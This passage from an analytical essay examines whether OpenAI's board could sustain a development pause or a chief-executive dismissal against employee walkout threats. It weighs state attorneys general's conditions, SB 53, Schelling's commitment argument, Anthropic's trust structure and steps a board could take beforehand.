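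Researchers who disliked the pause could have left for Anthropic. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to keep going, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's researchers didn't leave in large numbers, probably because they could expect the pause to end soon and management had ordered it.

A halt of a year or more would be much harder to sustain. If 3% of the research staff left each month, about 31% would be gone after a year. Directors who had stopped development might not mind losing these researchers, but the researchers would probably join labs that were still training models. The halt could then move the dangerous work to a competitor instead of stopping it.

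Employees' threat to leave would be weaker if every leading developer stopped together, because researchers who quit could not continue the work at another leading lab. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the pacing petition in July asked for international work toward a coordinated slowdown. An international agreement to slow down would give OpenAI's board more freedom to halt development than any change to its legal powers could.

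OpenAI's own promises help less. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches critical capabilities. But in May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules, and Not For Private Gain found that it omits this commitment. The promise to stop is therefore missing from the document that California can most easily enforce. Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the framework it adopts, though that amount would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

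### The reversal of May 2025

State officials have pushed OpenAI into changing a plan that suited its investors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the restructuring in October 2024, when OpenAI still wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

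The department was describing its own success, and former employees and other critics had also campaigned against the plan. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its mind about the law. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office that many of its critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It probably gave way because a court fight with two states could have delayed the restructuring past SoftBank's year-end deadline.

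Because the attorneys general opposed full separation, SoftBank and the other investors had little to gain by holding out for it. They could either invest on terms the states would accept or not invest.

### When a board cannot lawfully give way

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller is holding out for nearly that much. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $16,500 would then cost the buyer $21,500, more than the house is worth to them, so a seller who knows about the bet has no reason to hold out for more than $16,000.

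A board that can't lawfully reverse a decision is in a similar position. If a decision would halve the company's value, a successful threat saves the employee in the equity example $5 million and a failed one costs $3 million. The threat therefore makes financial sense only if the chance that the board will give way is greater than three in eight. A law that made the board very unlikely to yield would remove that reason to threaten, but only if employees knew about it before the dispute and believed that the directors could not get around it.

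The conditions OpenAI accepted in October 2025 slow some of the changes that staff might demand by threatening to leave. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before weakening its Class N rights, and also before a change of control or a new company mission. The notice doesn't count as filed until it is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. The 2023 crisis lasted five days, so staff could not force one of these changes through as quickly.

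But the memorandum gives the attorney general no express veto. After 21 days the board could go ahead unless a court stopped it.

The safety conditions require the company's directors to put the mission first in safety and security decisions, so they could not lawfully release a dangerous model merely to protect shareholders' returns. The directors can cite this rule to investors who complain about lost profits, but they could still yield to a walkout by researchers, because losing most of them could itself count as harm to the mission.

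Employees and investors also can't tell how far the safety committee's power extends, because that power rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the relevant wording and explain what it counts as a safety or security decision. Until OpenAI does, people who want a model released can reasonably hope that pressure will work.

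Neither state set conditions on who runs the company. The directors could dismiss Altman and reinstate him within days without notifying California. They could also appoint their own successors and resign, as most of the old board did in 2023. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover replacing most of the board, but notice alone would not prevent it. The states' conditions therefore protect the board least when it dismisses the chief executive, the only decision that a threat to leave is known to have reversed.

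### Who can enforce the conditions

California's attorney general and OpenAI are the only parties to the memorandum. They agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's consent. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

Private critics have had less success in court. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims only because he had sued too late, which leaves open whether a donor who sued in time could hold the directors to the mission.

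Bonta's office told Bracy's coalition that it was investigating OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, says the office is also investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But an attorney general might hesitate to insist on a board decision that was driving employees out in large numbers. The memorandum itself says OpenAI provides thousands of jobs in California and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit.

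Even a strict, well-enforced law could bind only the directors, and employees could still leave. The board in the earlier example gains 20 for the mission by holding firm and loses 100 if the staff walk out. When the chance of a walkout is 45%, it does better by giving way. Suppose the law forbids giving way. If the chance then falls to 15% because many employees were bluffing, the board ends up 5 better off on average than if it had yielded. If the chance falls only to 30%, the board ends up 10 worse off on average, with no lawful way to change course.

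A binding rule is more useful for delaying a model, which few people would leave over, than for dismissing a chief executive whom another company is eager to hire. The states may therefore have been wise to leave the chief executive out of their conditions, although they have not given this as their reason.

Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, divides legal control differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The four directors appointed by the trust could presumably outvote the rest and dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a founder. The founders could not vote those four out, but they could threaten to leave and take their colleagues with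 them, much as Altman's allies did. Their votes would also give them legal power that Altman lacked. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

### What a board could do beforehand

OpenAI's board could make a future dismissal easier to sustain by preparing for it. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it relied on a memo full of secondhand claims and never gave staff a proper explanation. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. If the board had commissioned a review first, it would have had findings to publish with its decision, though the review might also have persuaded the directors to keep Altman.

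Directors who wanted to dismiss the chief executive would need a successor who had agreed to take the job and defend the decision. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer, an expert witness, testified under questioning by one of Musk's lawyers that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a board's work. A board that discussed succession every year could get to know several candidates without signaling that it was about to dismiss anyone.

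Winning over senior researchers is riskier, because any of them might warn the chief executive. If each person consulted had a 5% chance of revealing the plan, the chance of a leak would be about 14% with three people and 40% with ten. An openly announced review would avoid much of this risk, since the directors could question staff without hiding why. It would give the chief executive time to organize support, but also give employees time to hear the evidence.

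The company could also pay key people to stay. Paying $20 million each to 100 researchers who stayed for a year after a change of leadership would cost $2 billion, less than a third of what OpenAI spent on employees' shares in August. The money would do little to keep people who had lost confidence in the board, but it could persuade others to wait and see how the new chief executive performed.

The memorandum also gives the directors a way to find out, before a crisis, which computing contracts they could expand. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could use this right to get its own analysts and legal support.

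By September 2026, the Foundation apparently had no staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had four members. Altman is a director of the Foundation, so the other directors would have to prepare without him.

The board now has a director whom many researchers are likely to respect, Paul Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation credits him with foundational work on training models from human feedback. He could explain a decision to technical staff more credibly than the outside directors of 2023.

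Preparation would have to reduce both the chance of a walkout and the damage it would do. In the earlier example, if better explanations and a respected successor cut the chance from 45% to 25%, the expected loss would still be 25, more than the 20 the board gains by holding firm. If retention pay and secure computing contracts also cut the damage from 100 to 70, the expected loss would fall to 17.5, less than that gain, and the board could hold firm.
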